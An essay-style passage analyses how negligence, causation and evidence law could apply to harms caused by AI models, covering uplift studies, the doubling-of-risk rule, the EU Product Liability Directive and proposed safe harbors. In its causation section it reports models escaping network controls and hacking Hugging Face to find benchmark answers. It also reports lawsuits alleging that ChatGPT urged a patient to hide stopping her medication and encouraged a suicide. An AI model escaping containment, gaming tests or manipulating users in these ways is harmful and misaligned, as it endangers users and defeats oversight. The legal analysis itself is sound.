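Better evaluation would narrow only part of the estimate. The reduction in probability is the chance that someone will attempt an attack that would succeed without the safeguard, multiplied by the share of such attempts that the safeguard stops. Testers can estimate that share in a safeguard evaluation. If they find that the safeguard stops 90 percent of such attempts, the chance of an attempt has to exceed about 0.56 percent for the safeguard to be worth its cost. Testing the model can't reveal that chance, because it depends on how many capable people want to cause harm.

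The formula is still useful. At the same uncertain probabilities, a precaution costing $500,000 would be worth taking even at the bottom of the range. The answer can also be clear when the possible loss is very large. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer can spend $10 million on safety and leave a 1 percent chance of a $200 billion catastrophe, spend $50 million and leave 0.5 percent, or spend $200 million and leave 0.1 percent. The first step up costs $40 million more and saves $1 billion in expected losses. The second costs another $150 million and saves $800 million. Both steps would still be worth taking if the true reductions in risk were only a fifth as large. So a court can fault a developer for omitting a cheap precaution, or an expensive one against an enormous loss, on quite poor evidence. Expensive safeguards against large but uncertain harms are harder to judge.

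Weil, who favors strict liability, argues that if science offers no way to predict or prevent a model's behavior, a court cannot identify a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can treat the release itself as careless when the remaining risk is too high, as courts have done with drugs too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by claiming that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. Each developer claimed instead to have taken reasonable precautions. Ramakrishnan seems right about the law, but a jury still needs some idea of how high the remaining risk was to decide whether it was too high.

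### Relying on industry custom

Courts often avoid these calculations by asking what other companies do. If most frontier developers test for a dangerous ability and the defendant didn't, the plaintiff has strong evidence of breach without estimating any probabilities. Violating a safety statute can have the same effect, or even establish breach.

Custom is a much worse guide to reasonable care when the whole industry is careless. A handful of companies could all skip the same expensive test and then cite one another as proof that skipping it was normal. Under ordinary negligence law, a common practice can still be unreasonable. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case in which a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of reasonable care even though tugs commonly went without one. Hand, again writing for the court, could see that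 a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo.

But that answer depends on numbers. A judge can compare the price of a radio with the value of a cargo, but to find the whole AI industry negligent for omitting a $50 million safeguard, a court would need the same estimate it had relied on custom to avoid making. Without measurement, courts can use custom mainly against companies that do less than their competitors.

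Choi nevertheless thinks AI developers may need a standard based more firmly on custom, like the one for doctors and lawyers. A doctor who follows an established minority school of thought is not negligent just because most colleagues disagree. Choi argues that such a standard suits a field whose practices are changing quickly, and that it would make experts testify publicly about what the industry actually does. Courts could still punish obviously unacceptable practices. But doctors developed their customs over generations, while a few competing companies are setting AI's customs now and have a financial interest in making them cheap to follow.

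An injured person may also struggle to find anyone who understands the technology and is willing to testify that the industry tests too little. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading developers founded, and largely staff, many of the independent groups that test those developers' models. Some probably still own shares in their old employers, and the groups depend on the developers for access to the models.

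One of Ramakrishnan's suggestions for legislators would make industry custom a more demanding standard. A developer that wrongfully caused a catastrophe would face extra penalties if it had omitted a concrete precaution that at least one comparable developer used, and if that precaution could plausibly have prevented the catastrophe. The most careful company would then set the standard for the rest, but the rule would not cover tests that no company runs.

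Written standards could give courts a benchmark for reasonable care from outside the industry. Kierans and colleagues argue that the AI Risk Management Framework, although voluntary, may already carry weight in American negligence cases. But Choi notes that it leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment". A plaintiff could use it to show that a developer had no proper process for measuring risk, but it would be little help in showing that a measured risk was too high.

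### Holding developers to their own rules

A developer's published safety framework can be a more precise benchmark than anything the industry has agreed on. If the developer promised in it to run a particular test before release and then skipped the test, the plaintiff can prove a specific failure without estimating the risk, because the developer has already said what it considers necessary.

Lawyers have begun to use other company documents this way. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a plan for her to come off her seizure medication and urged her to hide it from her doctors. Their complaint cites the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the Model Spec bars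 users from overriding the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but gives less force to its guidance on medical advice. The family says this proves that OpenAI knew how to build the limit that would have saved her. OpenAI had not yet answered in court, and the allegations are unproven.

The argument is clever because it uses a protection the company built as evidence about one it didn't. It shows that a firm rule was feasible, but not that the same kind of rule would work as well for medicine, where a refusal can also hurt people.

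A company judged by its own rules can set them low. A developer that promises three tests and runs all three has kept its word, but it may have been far less careful than one that promises ten and runs nine. Courts should therefore treat a broken promise as evidence of carelessness and a kept one as weak evidence of care. Lawsuits like the Wan family's may also lead companies to publish less. California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety protocols, but developers can still make them vague.

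### Treating misbehavior as evidence of breach

Under Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction doctrine, some plaintiffs would not have to identify a precaution that the developer failed to take. Normally a plaintiff has a burden of production, which means she must offer enough evidence of breach for a reasonable jury to find in her favor, or the judge will end the case. The doctrine would let her meet that burden by showing that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way, for example by encouraging a user to kill himself. The jury would then be allowed, but not required, to find the developer negligent without further proof of breach. She would still need to prove injury and causation. In a stronger version, the developer would have to persuade the jury that it had been careful.

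The idea extends an old rule, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer negligence from the kind of accident that ordinarily happens because someone was careless. Ramakrishnan reasons that a serious malfunction strongly suggests the developer either missed a large risk that a reasonable precaution would have detected, or knew about the risk and released the model anyway.

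The strength of that inference depends on how often careful developers have such malfunctions. Suppose a very careful company reduces seriously harmful replies to one in a million conversations. With 10 million conversations a day, it would still produce about ten such replies daily. A single terrible conversation would then be poor evidence of negligence, though a pattern of them would be much better. The doctrine still faces the measurement problem, because nobody has reliable figures for the rate a careful company should achieve. But it moves that problem to the developer, which can answer the inference with its test results and incident records. That seems fair, since the developer has this evidence and the plaintiff usually doesn't.

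Courts would also have to define "malfunction." One of Ramakrishnan's definitions covers conduct that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, and another covers conduct that violates clear safety expectations. Both fit the chatbot cases well but fit misuse less well, because a model that competently writes a computer worm for a criminal has in one sense worked as designed. A further definition covers behavior that goes against the developer's specific intentions, which could include writing the worm if the developer meant the model to refuse. But this definition would reward developers for having few specific intentions. Ramakrishnan therefore includes intentions that it would be negligent not to have, so the jury would again have to decide what reasonable care required.

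Another objection is that plaintiffs who no longer need to prove fault will stop looking for evidence of it, so the public will learn less about how companies make decisions. Ramakrishnan thinks it is wrong to make injured people prove fault just to inform the public. He also expects plaintiffs to keep looking, because evidence of serious wrongdoing increases damages. The early complaints against OpenAI, which contain detailed allegations about rushed testing, support this expectation.

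### The incentive not to investigate

Under all of these approaches, plaintiffs can use a developer's knowledge against it. If a company tests for a danger and finds one, a plaintiff can demand the record. That record can help prove that the model was capable of causing the harm. It also shows that the company knew of the danger, which can expose it to punitive damages on top of compensation. A company that never ran the test has no such record. Tort lawyers know this pattern from toxic chemicals, where a manufacturer could rationally decide that testing its product was against its interests.

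Ramakrishnan considers the problem worse for AI than for most products. Federal agencies can demand tests or information from the makers of cars and chemicals, but American AI developers face no comparable regime. Much of the expertise is also inside the companies, so if they don't look for a new danger, others may not find it for a long time. Liability can also affect how a company releases a model, because a model used through the company's servers leaves logs that may later connect it to a crime, while one that anyone can download generally doesn't.

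Failing to test can itself be negligent, and deliberately avoiding a test can be worse. This argument works when the missing test is obvious. For a danger that nobody has studied, the plaintiff has to convince a jury that a reasonable developer would have invented the test and that its result would have changed what the developer did.

Negligence law also gives companies a reason to test, because good testing offers some protection in court. OpenAI relies on that protection in its answer to the Raine suit. But the benefit of testing depends on what the company would do about bad results. A developer willing to fix the problems it finds has good reason to test, whereas one that would launch on schedule regardless is better off not knowing about them, even though its model most needs testing.

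Legislators could try to change that calculation. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a developer that injures someone and had not taken reasonable measures to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired competent independent evaluators. Executives who had hired no such evaluators could be personally liable after a catastrophe. These penalties would give developers more reason to look for harms, but they apply only after a plaintiff wins, so they would do little to deter a developer that expects nobody to trace the harm to its model.

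In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature and that the country should build on tort law instead. He now thinks that dangerous capabilities are emerging and that no change to liability rules is likely to overcome developers' incentive to stay ignorant of their systems' risks. He wants the law to require developers to investigate those risks, and to give independent parties the power to check that they do so before anyone is hurt.

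A legal duty to test would take away developers' option of not knowing, but it may not make them very curious. Japan's nuclear operators had formal safety procedures before the Fukushima disaster, yet research that Kierans and colleagues cite found a practice of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. A developer under a duty to test could likewise choose an easy test and file the result. Someone would have to specify which tests count and how hard testers must try.

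## Proving that the model caused the harm

A plaintiff who proves that a developer was careless must also prove that the carelessness caused her injury. The usual test is but-for causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. She must show that this is more likely than not, which courts often treat as a probability above 50 percent.

The evidence a plaintiff needs depends on how the model was involved. When someone uses a model to build a weapon, the dispute is mostly about uplift, meaning how much the model added to what he could have done without it. When a chatbot encourages a user to harm himself, his ability to do so is rarely in doubt, so the dispute is about whether the conversation influenced him. When an AI agent breaks into a company's servers on its own, there is no human attacker whose unaided ability anyone could measure, and the main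 question is whose agent it was. Courts therefore need measurements of uplift mainly in misuse cases.

### Conversations that influence a user

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, both sides rely on the same chat history. The family says it shows ChatGPT encouraging Adam Raine's suicide. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told ChatGPT he had suicidal thoughts years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI added that if anything caused the death, it was at least partly Raine's own misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

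A chat transcript is unusually good evidence of influence. Jurors can see whether a plan first appeared in Raine's messages or in ChatGPT's, and whether he then did what ChatGPT suggested. But they can't know what he would have done if ChatGPT had ended the conversation. An expert could replay his messages to a safer version of the model and show how its answers differ, but nobody can test how Raine would have responded to them.

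California juries decide whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. The conduct doesn't have to be the only cause, so Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts are not a complete defense. But the standard instruction usually adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, so the jury still has to decide but-for causation.

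The case has moved slowly. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated it with eleven other suits, over the Raine family's opposition, and stayed them all until a trial judge took over (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that in October the advocacy group behind four new suits expected those suits to join the proceeding.

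One set of conversations can also raise two causal questions. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his estate sued in federal court. The federal judge allowed both suits to continue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that the cause of the mother's death and the cause of the son's suicide were not necessarily the same question.

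In the Wan family's suit over the seizure medication, the transcripts cover only the first part of the causal chain. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* reports that, according to the complaint, the examiner found little of the drug in Bowen Wan's body and attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. That condition also kills people who take their medication. A jury could be certain that ChatGPT persuaded her to stop and still not know whether stopping killed her. Doctors would have to estimate how much the risk rises when patients stop taking the drug, so the case may depend on statistics about the drug rather than the model.

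### Agents that act on their own

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to ExploitGym, the test they were taking.

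Measuring uplift would add nothing here. No person was trying to break into Hugging Face, so without the models there would have been no intrusion. The models were trying to pass a test rather than do damage, but that doesn't affect causation.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned its models were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked. In a July update, OpenAI (2026) said that it was working with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its account of what the models had done. It also commissioned the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research, though Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13.

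Hugging Face could publish its own technical account of the attack. A smaller victim might have only an unfamiliar network address, while the developer holds the records that connect that address to a model. Without those records, the victim may never learn whom to sue.

Even complete logs don't show which missing precaution would have prevented the intrusion. If the plaintiff blames weak network isolation, engineers can rebuild the test environment with stronger isolation and see whether the same attack route still works. This safeguard evaluation is relatively easy because the testers already know how the attack happened.

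Government lawsuits may need less causal proof, because state consumer-protection laws generally let an attorney general seek penalties for deceptive claims without proving that those claims injured a particular person. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly for making unfounded claims that its products were safe. Bernard and Hendrix report that the complaints cite the company's admissions about Hugging Face, and that Iowa added a count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

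### Misuse and the doubling of risk

In misuse cases, defendants can argue that the attacker would have found the same help elsewhere. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reports that OpenAI has argued in the Florida State University suits that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. Plaintiffs therefore have good reason to emphasize a chatbot's encouragement of the attacker over the information it provided. One of the Florida suits alleges that ChatGPT told the gunman what would bring a shooting more national attention, so that case is partly about influence.

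For weapons that few people can make, statistics may be the only evidence of what the attacker could have done alone. Courts have faced this problem for decades with drugs and industrial chemicals. Experts can seldom tell from a tumor what caused it, so they compare how often the disease occurs in exposed and unexposed people. The relative risk, *RR*, is the first rate divided by the second. The uplift ratio *U* is the same quantity when performance is measured by a success rate.

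Suppose that 10 people in 1,000 would succeed at a task with ordinary tools and 20 in 1,000 would succeed with a model. If the 20 include the 10 who would have succeeded anyway, the model made the difference for the other 10. The chance that a successful attacker, picked at random, needed the model is 10/20, or 50 percent. With *p*₁ for the success rate with the model and *p*₀ for the rate without it:

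probability of causation = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ = 1 − 1/*RR*

The result exceeds 50 percent only when *RR* is greater than 2. Some courts therefore require statistical evidence that the exposure more than doubled the risk. The Texas Supreme Court adopted a version of this rule in 1997, while New Jersey's highest court had refused in 1992 to make doubling a strict requirement.

### The trial of novices in a biology laboratory

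Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet but no language models. The models ran without their safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests.

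All participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks on five tasks that together represent the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus is not known to cause disease. Participants received an objective for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used a model.

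Hong and colleagues decided in advance to judge the models by how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The relative risk was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The formula gives a negative number when the relative risk is below 1, and courts would treat that as zero.

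So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, which weakens it as evidence for a defendant. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. They calculate that, at the rates they actually saw, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which here means nearly doubling the success rate.

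After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It estimates that access to language models makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The formula turns that estimate into a 29 percent probability of causation. The upper end of the interval gives 62 percent, which would be enough for the plaintiff to win.

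A plaintiff's expert might reply that making a virus takes several steps and that the gain compounds. If a model multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of five steps, it would multiply the chance of completing all five by 1.4⁵, or about 5.4. The probability of causation would then be 81 percent.

| Estimate | Relative risk (95% interval) | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|
| Three core tasks, as observed | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0%, with an upper end of 62% |
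| Three core tasks, estimated after the fact | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) | 24%, with an upper end of 57% |
| One typical task, estimated after the fact | 1.4 (0.74 to 2.62) | 29%, with an upper end of 62% |
| Five steps at 1.4 each, hypothetical | 5.4 | 81% |

The trial gives little support to the compounding argument. If a model multiplied success by 1.4 at each of three steps, it would multiply overall success by 2.7, but Hong and colleagues estimate a multiplier of only 1.32 for the three core tasks together. The gains would compound fully only if the model helped just as much at later steps, among the people who had passed the earlier ones. Those people are probably the most capable and may need less help. Easy steps also leave less room for improvement. In the cell-growing task, 55.3 percent of people without models succeeded, so even a perfect assistant could not have multiplied that rate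 by more than about 1.8.

Neither 29 nor 81 percent would be enough to decide a real case. The trial gave participants a working laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find, but only eight weeks. Participants with models had got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and some might have finished if they'd had more time. Models have improved since mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

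Evidence about the particular attacker could easily outweigh these averages. If his logs show that he had failed at one step for months, asked the model about it and succeeded the next day, a jury would learn more from that than from any relative risk. A long chat history alone would prove much less, because heavier users in the trial were not measurably more likely to succeed at growing cells.

The attacker's opinion of how much the model helped would also be weak evidence. As the trial went on, people without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that the models had helped.

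### Objections to the formula

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have argued since the 1980s that 1 − 1/*RR* is not, in general, the probability of causation. The formula counts only the net increase in cases, so if an exposure causes some cases and prevents others, it misses some of the people the exposure affected.

In the cell-growing task, if the observed rates are taken as exact, 688 people in 1,000 would succeed with a model and 553 would succeed without one. By the formula, the model caused 135 of the 688 successes, or 20 percent. That is correct only if the model never caused anyone to fail who would otherwise have succeeded. But models can give bad advice, and in the DNA task they often produced wrong sequences. If bad advice ruined some attempts at growing cells, the model must have caused more than 135 of the successes for the total to still be 688.

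The model could have made the difference for at most 447 people, because only that many would have failed without it. That is 65 percent of the 688. These success rates are therefore compatible with any probability of causation from 20 to 65 percent, and a larger trial with the same rates would not narrow the range. A relative risk below 2 doesn't prove that the model probably made no difference, but plaintiffs still have to produce evidence that it did.

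Timing is a separate problem. An exposure can bring forward an illness that would have come later anyway, and a count of cases at the end of a study does not show this. Participants with models succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier than the others. If an attacker would have been ready a week later without the model, a court would have to decide whether the later attack would have been the same harm. That attack might have injured different people, or the police might have found the attacker first.

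The doubling rule also makes a developer's liability depend on small differences in relative risk. A relative risk of 1.9 implies a 47 percent probability that the model caused the harm, so the victim receives no compensation, while 2.1 implies 52 percent and full compensation. No uplift study published so far could distinguish between those two values.

### Compared with what?

A relative risk depends on what the attacker would have used instead of the defendant's model. Suppose his chance of success was 1 percent with a search engine, 3 percent with the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) and 4 percent with the defendant's model. If he would have used the search engine, *RR* is 4 and the probability of causation is 75 percent. If he would have used the open-weight model, *RR* is 1.33 and the probability is 25 percent. The plaintiff therefore wins only if the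 baseline is the search engine, even though nobody disputes the success rates.

Hong and colleagues compared three companies' models, as a group, with no language models. That comparison helps a government judge whether AI has made biological weapons easier to build. It is much less useful for showing whether one company's model made a difference to a person who could have switched to another's.

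The right baseline depends on what the developer did wrong. If the mistake was releasing the model, the court has to imagine a world without that model but with all the others. If it was leaving out a filter, the court has to imagine the same model with the filter and ask whether the attacker would have got past it, given up or gone elsewhere. The biology trial provides no evidence on the filter question, because none of its participants used a model with safety classifiers on.

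Applied strictly, this test could excuse everyone. If two careless developers offer equally dangerous models, each can say that the attacker would have used the other's. Courts reject a similar excuse when two negligently set fires merge and destroy a house that either would have burned down alone, and hold both parties liable. It is uncertain whether they would also reject the excuse when the attacker never used the rival model. They probably should, because otherwise each careless release would make it easier for the next careless developer to avoid liability.

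The baseline for measuring uplift also changes as open-weight models improve, so an older commercial model provides less uplift over time even if the model itself stays the same. Breach depends on what the developer should have known at release, while causation depends on what else the attacker could have used at the time of the attack. A careful uplift study from the month of release may therefore be good evidence of breach but poor evidence of causation in an attack two years later.

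Even the search-engine baseline is becoming artificial, because most people will never again search online without seeing AI summaries. To keep language models away from the control group, Hong and colleagues had to block the summaries that search engines now display.

### Getting an evaluation before a jury

In American federal courts, a judge decides whether jurors may hear an expert. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the side offering the expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony would help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider a method's error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether it has been tested, peer reviewed and generally accepted in its field.

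*Daubert* was a case about statistical causation. Two families blamed Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, for their children's birth defects. When the case returned to the appeals court in 1995, the judges excluded the families' experts, largely because they could not show that the drug had more than doubled the risk. Without that testimony, the families could not prove their case. Excluding experts usually hurts plaintiffs more than defendants, because plaintiffs have to prove causation and defendants only have to cast doubt on it.

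The biology trial would do fairly well under these factors. Its researchers randomized the participants, hid the group assignments from the assessors, registered the main outcome in advance and reported intervals. But a plaintiff would want to rely on the 1.4 estimate, which the researchers calculated only after the main comparison had shown no benefit. The defendant would also argue that a trial of novices using mid-2025 models is weak evidence about this attacker and this model. The Supreme Court has held that a judge can exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide.

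Many other evaluations are more vulnerable. A benchmark score without an error estimate does badly on the error-rate factor. A red-team exercise, in which specialists improvise attacks on a model, may have no fixed procedure to repeat. Experts may also be unable to repeat a test once a company retires the model. Bowen Wan used GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT the day after her estimated death, so experts for her family would need OpenAI's help to test it.

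A plaintiff can often use the developer's own reports without first proving that the developer's methods were sound. Rule 702 governs expert testimony, while the hearsay rules generally let a party introduce an opponent's own statements against that opponent. A plaintiff could therefore introduce a developer's announcement that its model "meaningfully" helps novices. But "meaningfully" doesn't specify a relative risk, so she may still need an expert to explain what the announcement implies about causation.

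Appeals courts give trial judges a lot of discretion in these decisions, so two judges could rule differently on the same evaluation. State courts have their own rules. Most of the ChatGPT suits are in California, where judges can exclude speculative expert opinions but do not apply *Daubert* itself.

### Rules that ease the burden of proof

Courts can start by ordering the developer to hand over its records. In California, a judge gave OpenAI only days to supply an alleged stalker's chat logs to the woman he had allegedly threatened, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that plaintiffs in the coordinated ChatGPT cases will also seek internal safety evaluations and red-team records, and that the main dispute will be over discovery.

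American courts sometimes go further and make the defendant disprove causation. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a third, who could not tell which of them had hit him. California's Supreme Court required each shooter to prove that his shot had not caused the injury. The rule could help the victim of an attacker who used two models when nobody can tell which supplied the decisive step, but only if both developers had been careless in releasing them.

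*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) may be more useful. A father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw it happen. The same court made the hotel prove that a lifeguard would not have saved them, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. By the same reasoning, a court could shift the burden of proof to a developer that carelessly failed to monitor its model and so has no record of what the attacker got from it.

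Awarding damages in proportion to the probability of causation would avoid the 50 percent cutoff. Many states let a patient recover damages for a lost chance of survival even when that chance was below one half. If courts treated misuse of a model the same way, a 29 percent probability that the model caused a $10 million injury would produce an award of $2.9 million. A small error in measuring uplift would then change the award slightly instead of reversing the verdict. So far courts have mostly limited this approach to medical negligence.

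The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) includes several such devices and covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove negligence. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to limits that protect trade secrets.

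A court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product violated mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. It must also presume that the defect caused the damage if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect.

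The directive eases the burden of proof further when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, and the court presumes whatever has been shown to be likely. The directive's recitals add that someone suing over an AI system need not explain how the system works to show that proof is excessively difficult. The directive does not define "likely", so national courts will have to decide how much less than ordinary proof it requires.

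The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. In a misuse case, it could do so by showing that the attacker would have succeeded with an open-weight model. Courts would still need to know the uplift, but the developer would lose if nobody could measure it.

These rules would help a family like the Raines more than a company like Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property unless they use it only for work, and the loss or corruption of data they don't use for work. The rules would also help Hugging Face less because the main model in the intrusion was an internal one that OpenAI had not put on the market.

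The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill that the advocacy group offers to US state legislatures, would classify frontier models as products. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design. If it blamed someone else's changes to the model, it would have to prove that those changes were substantial and that they caused the harm. Developers, distributors and deployers whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm (one close enough for the law to count) would each be liable for the whole loss, and could then divide it among themselves.

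The bill does not presume causation, however. Developers would have to keep logs and test results for at least six years after release. If they failed to produce them, a court could draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing records would have hurt the developer's case. The inference applies only to whether the model was defective, so a developer that lost the attacker's chat logs might be found to have tested inadequately, but the victim would still have to prove what the attacker could have done without the model. Legislators could fix this by extending the inference to causation, which would also give developers a stronger reason to keep the logs.

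## Writing a safe harbor around evaluation standards

A safe harbor reduces or removes liability for a developer that meets a stated standard. Legislators can use one to offset developers' incentive not to investigate their models, since good test results would then help the developer in court. In exchange, some injured people lose claims they would otherwise have won. Whether that trade is fair depends largely on how well the standard separates dangerous models from the rest.

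### The drafter's choices

The drafter of a safe harbor must first decide what the developer has to show. A certificate can cover a process, such as running a specified set of tests and keeping the records. An auditor can check that fairly easily, even if nobody knows how good the tests are. A certificate can instead cover a test result, such as a score below a danger threshold, but then it is only as reliable as the test. Or it can cover an outcome, such as how often a model injures people. The public cares most about outcomes, but nobody can observe them before release.

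Someone then has to issue the certificate, and someone has to pay for the work. A government agency may not have enough specialists. Private bodies can hire them more easily, but they usually depend on fees from the companies they judge.

The protection can also be stronger or weaker:

| Protection | What the developer gains in a negligence suit |
|---|---|
| Admissible evidence | The jury hears about the certificate and decides how much it matters |
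| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes the developer was careful until the plaintiff offers contrary evidence |
| Affirmative defense | The developer wins if it proves it met the standard, even if it was negligent |
| Immunity | The court dismisses the claim, often before the plaintiff can obtain any records |

A presumption of reasonable care can be weaker than it sounds. A plaintiff in a negligence case already has to produce evidence that the developer was careless. If that evidence is also enough to defeat the presumption, the developer gains very little, except perhaps against a plaintiff who relies on something like Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine.

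The strength of an affirmative defense depends on what the defendant has to prove. Ohio's 2018 cybersecurity law gives businesses a defense to tort claims that their poor security led to a data breach. The business must show that it maintained a written security program that reasonably conformed to a recognized framework, such as one from NIST. The plaintiff can dispute that, so the court still looks at what the business did. If the defendant instead had only to produce a certificate, the court would never examine its conduct, and the defense would be close to immunity.

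Finally, the drafter has to decide when the protection lapses. A certificate could end on a fixed date, after any substantial change to the model, or when the certifier withdraws it. Ohio gives businesses a year to catch up when the framework they follow is revised. That would be a long time for a frontier model, which its developer may change within weeks of certification.

### Ball's proposal

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on the White House's AI Action Plan, set out the best-known plan of this kind in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies with technical expertise and independence from the industry. A developer that chose to join one and follow its standards would be certified, and courts would not hold it liable when other people misused its models to cause harm. A developer would lose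 this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body could withdraw a developer's certificate, and the government could withdraw the body's license.

Ball thinks agencies are too slow to keep their rules current, and he doesn't want judges and juries with little technical knowledge to make AI policy one lawsuit at a time. Private bodies could revise their standards as models changed, and developers would know in advance what the law required.

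Limiting the safe harbor to misuse makes the exchange less one-sided, because plaintiffs in misuse cases already struggle to prove that the attacker needed the model and would often be giving up claims they were likely to lose. But Weil's argument for liability still applies. The threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason to look for dangers that no standard mentions yet, and a safe harbor lets them stop looking once they have met the standard.

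### SB 813, from shield to evidence

California's SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their records. In March its author, state senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with a plan for private certification of AI. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the versions that followed and the legislature's analyses of them.

| Version | What the private body would check | Effect in a lawsuit |
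|---|---|---|
| March 26, 2025 | Whether developers took "heightened care" and followed best practices | Affirmative defense, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 1, 2025 | Specific models and applications | Rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 5, 2026 | Models and applications, against measurable risk targets | None stated |
| July 2, 2026 | Systems and models, against minimum or advanced state standards | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the action |
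| Signed September 9, 2026 | In a covered audit, the internal controls needed to comply with state law | Nearly the same wording |

The March shield was much broader than the one in Ball's proposal. It covered all claims for personal injury or property damage, whether or not anyone had misused the model. It protected companies that deployed a certified model as well as its developer. The certificate had to be in force when the plaintiff was injured, so a developer could release a model first and certify it later.

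The Senate Judiciary Committee's scathing analysis in April 2025 gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system but puts the cars on public roads anyway, where one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the developer. The safe harbor was meant to encourage investigation, but it could also give companies a reason not to look for dangers in a model once it was certified, because knowing about them might help a plaintiff prove intent.

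The committee's staff also worried that private certifiers competing for clients would be tempted to lower their standards, and that each would audit its own independence from the industry. The attorney general would designate the certifiers but could not change the plans they submitted. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, told the committee that only a handful of organizations, including itself, were likely to qualify.

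Supporters, including a group of academics, replied that independent experts could keep up with the technology and government agencies could not. The Consumer Attorneys of California answered that courts could already consider good private standards without a safe harbor. They argued that a developer could tell the jury it had followed a certifier's standards if those standards were sound, and that an injured person should not lose her case because of poor ones.

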